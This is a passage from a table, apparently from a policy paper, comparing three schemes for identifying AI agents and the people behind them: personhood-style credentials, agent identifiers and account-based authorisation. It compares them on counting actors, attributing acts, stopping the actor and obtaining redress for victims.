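| Counting the actors | Limits how many accounts or comments each person can have, depending on the number of issuers | Counts instances and can group linked sub-agents, but doesn't count people | Groups the agents that one account authorised, but a person can have many accounts |
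| Attributing an act | Links activity on one service to one unnamed person | Leads to a deployer, whose records may lead to a user; may lead nowhere if the agent is self-run | Shows which account authorised the agent and what it was allowed to do |
| Stopping the actor | Lets a service ban a person, but doesn't switch off the agent | Lets a deployer shut down the agent, but its operator may return with a new ID | Lets the principal withdraw the agent's authority at services that check for it |
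| Obtaining redress | Gives the victim nobody to sue, unless a court can open an escrowed name | Can give the victim a company to pursue or ask for records | Provides evidence of what the principal approved, once the victim has found the principal |
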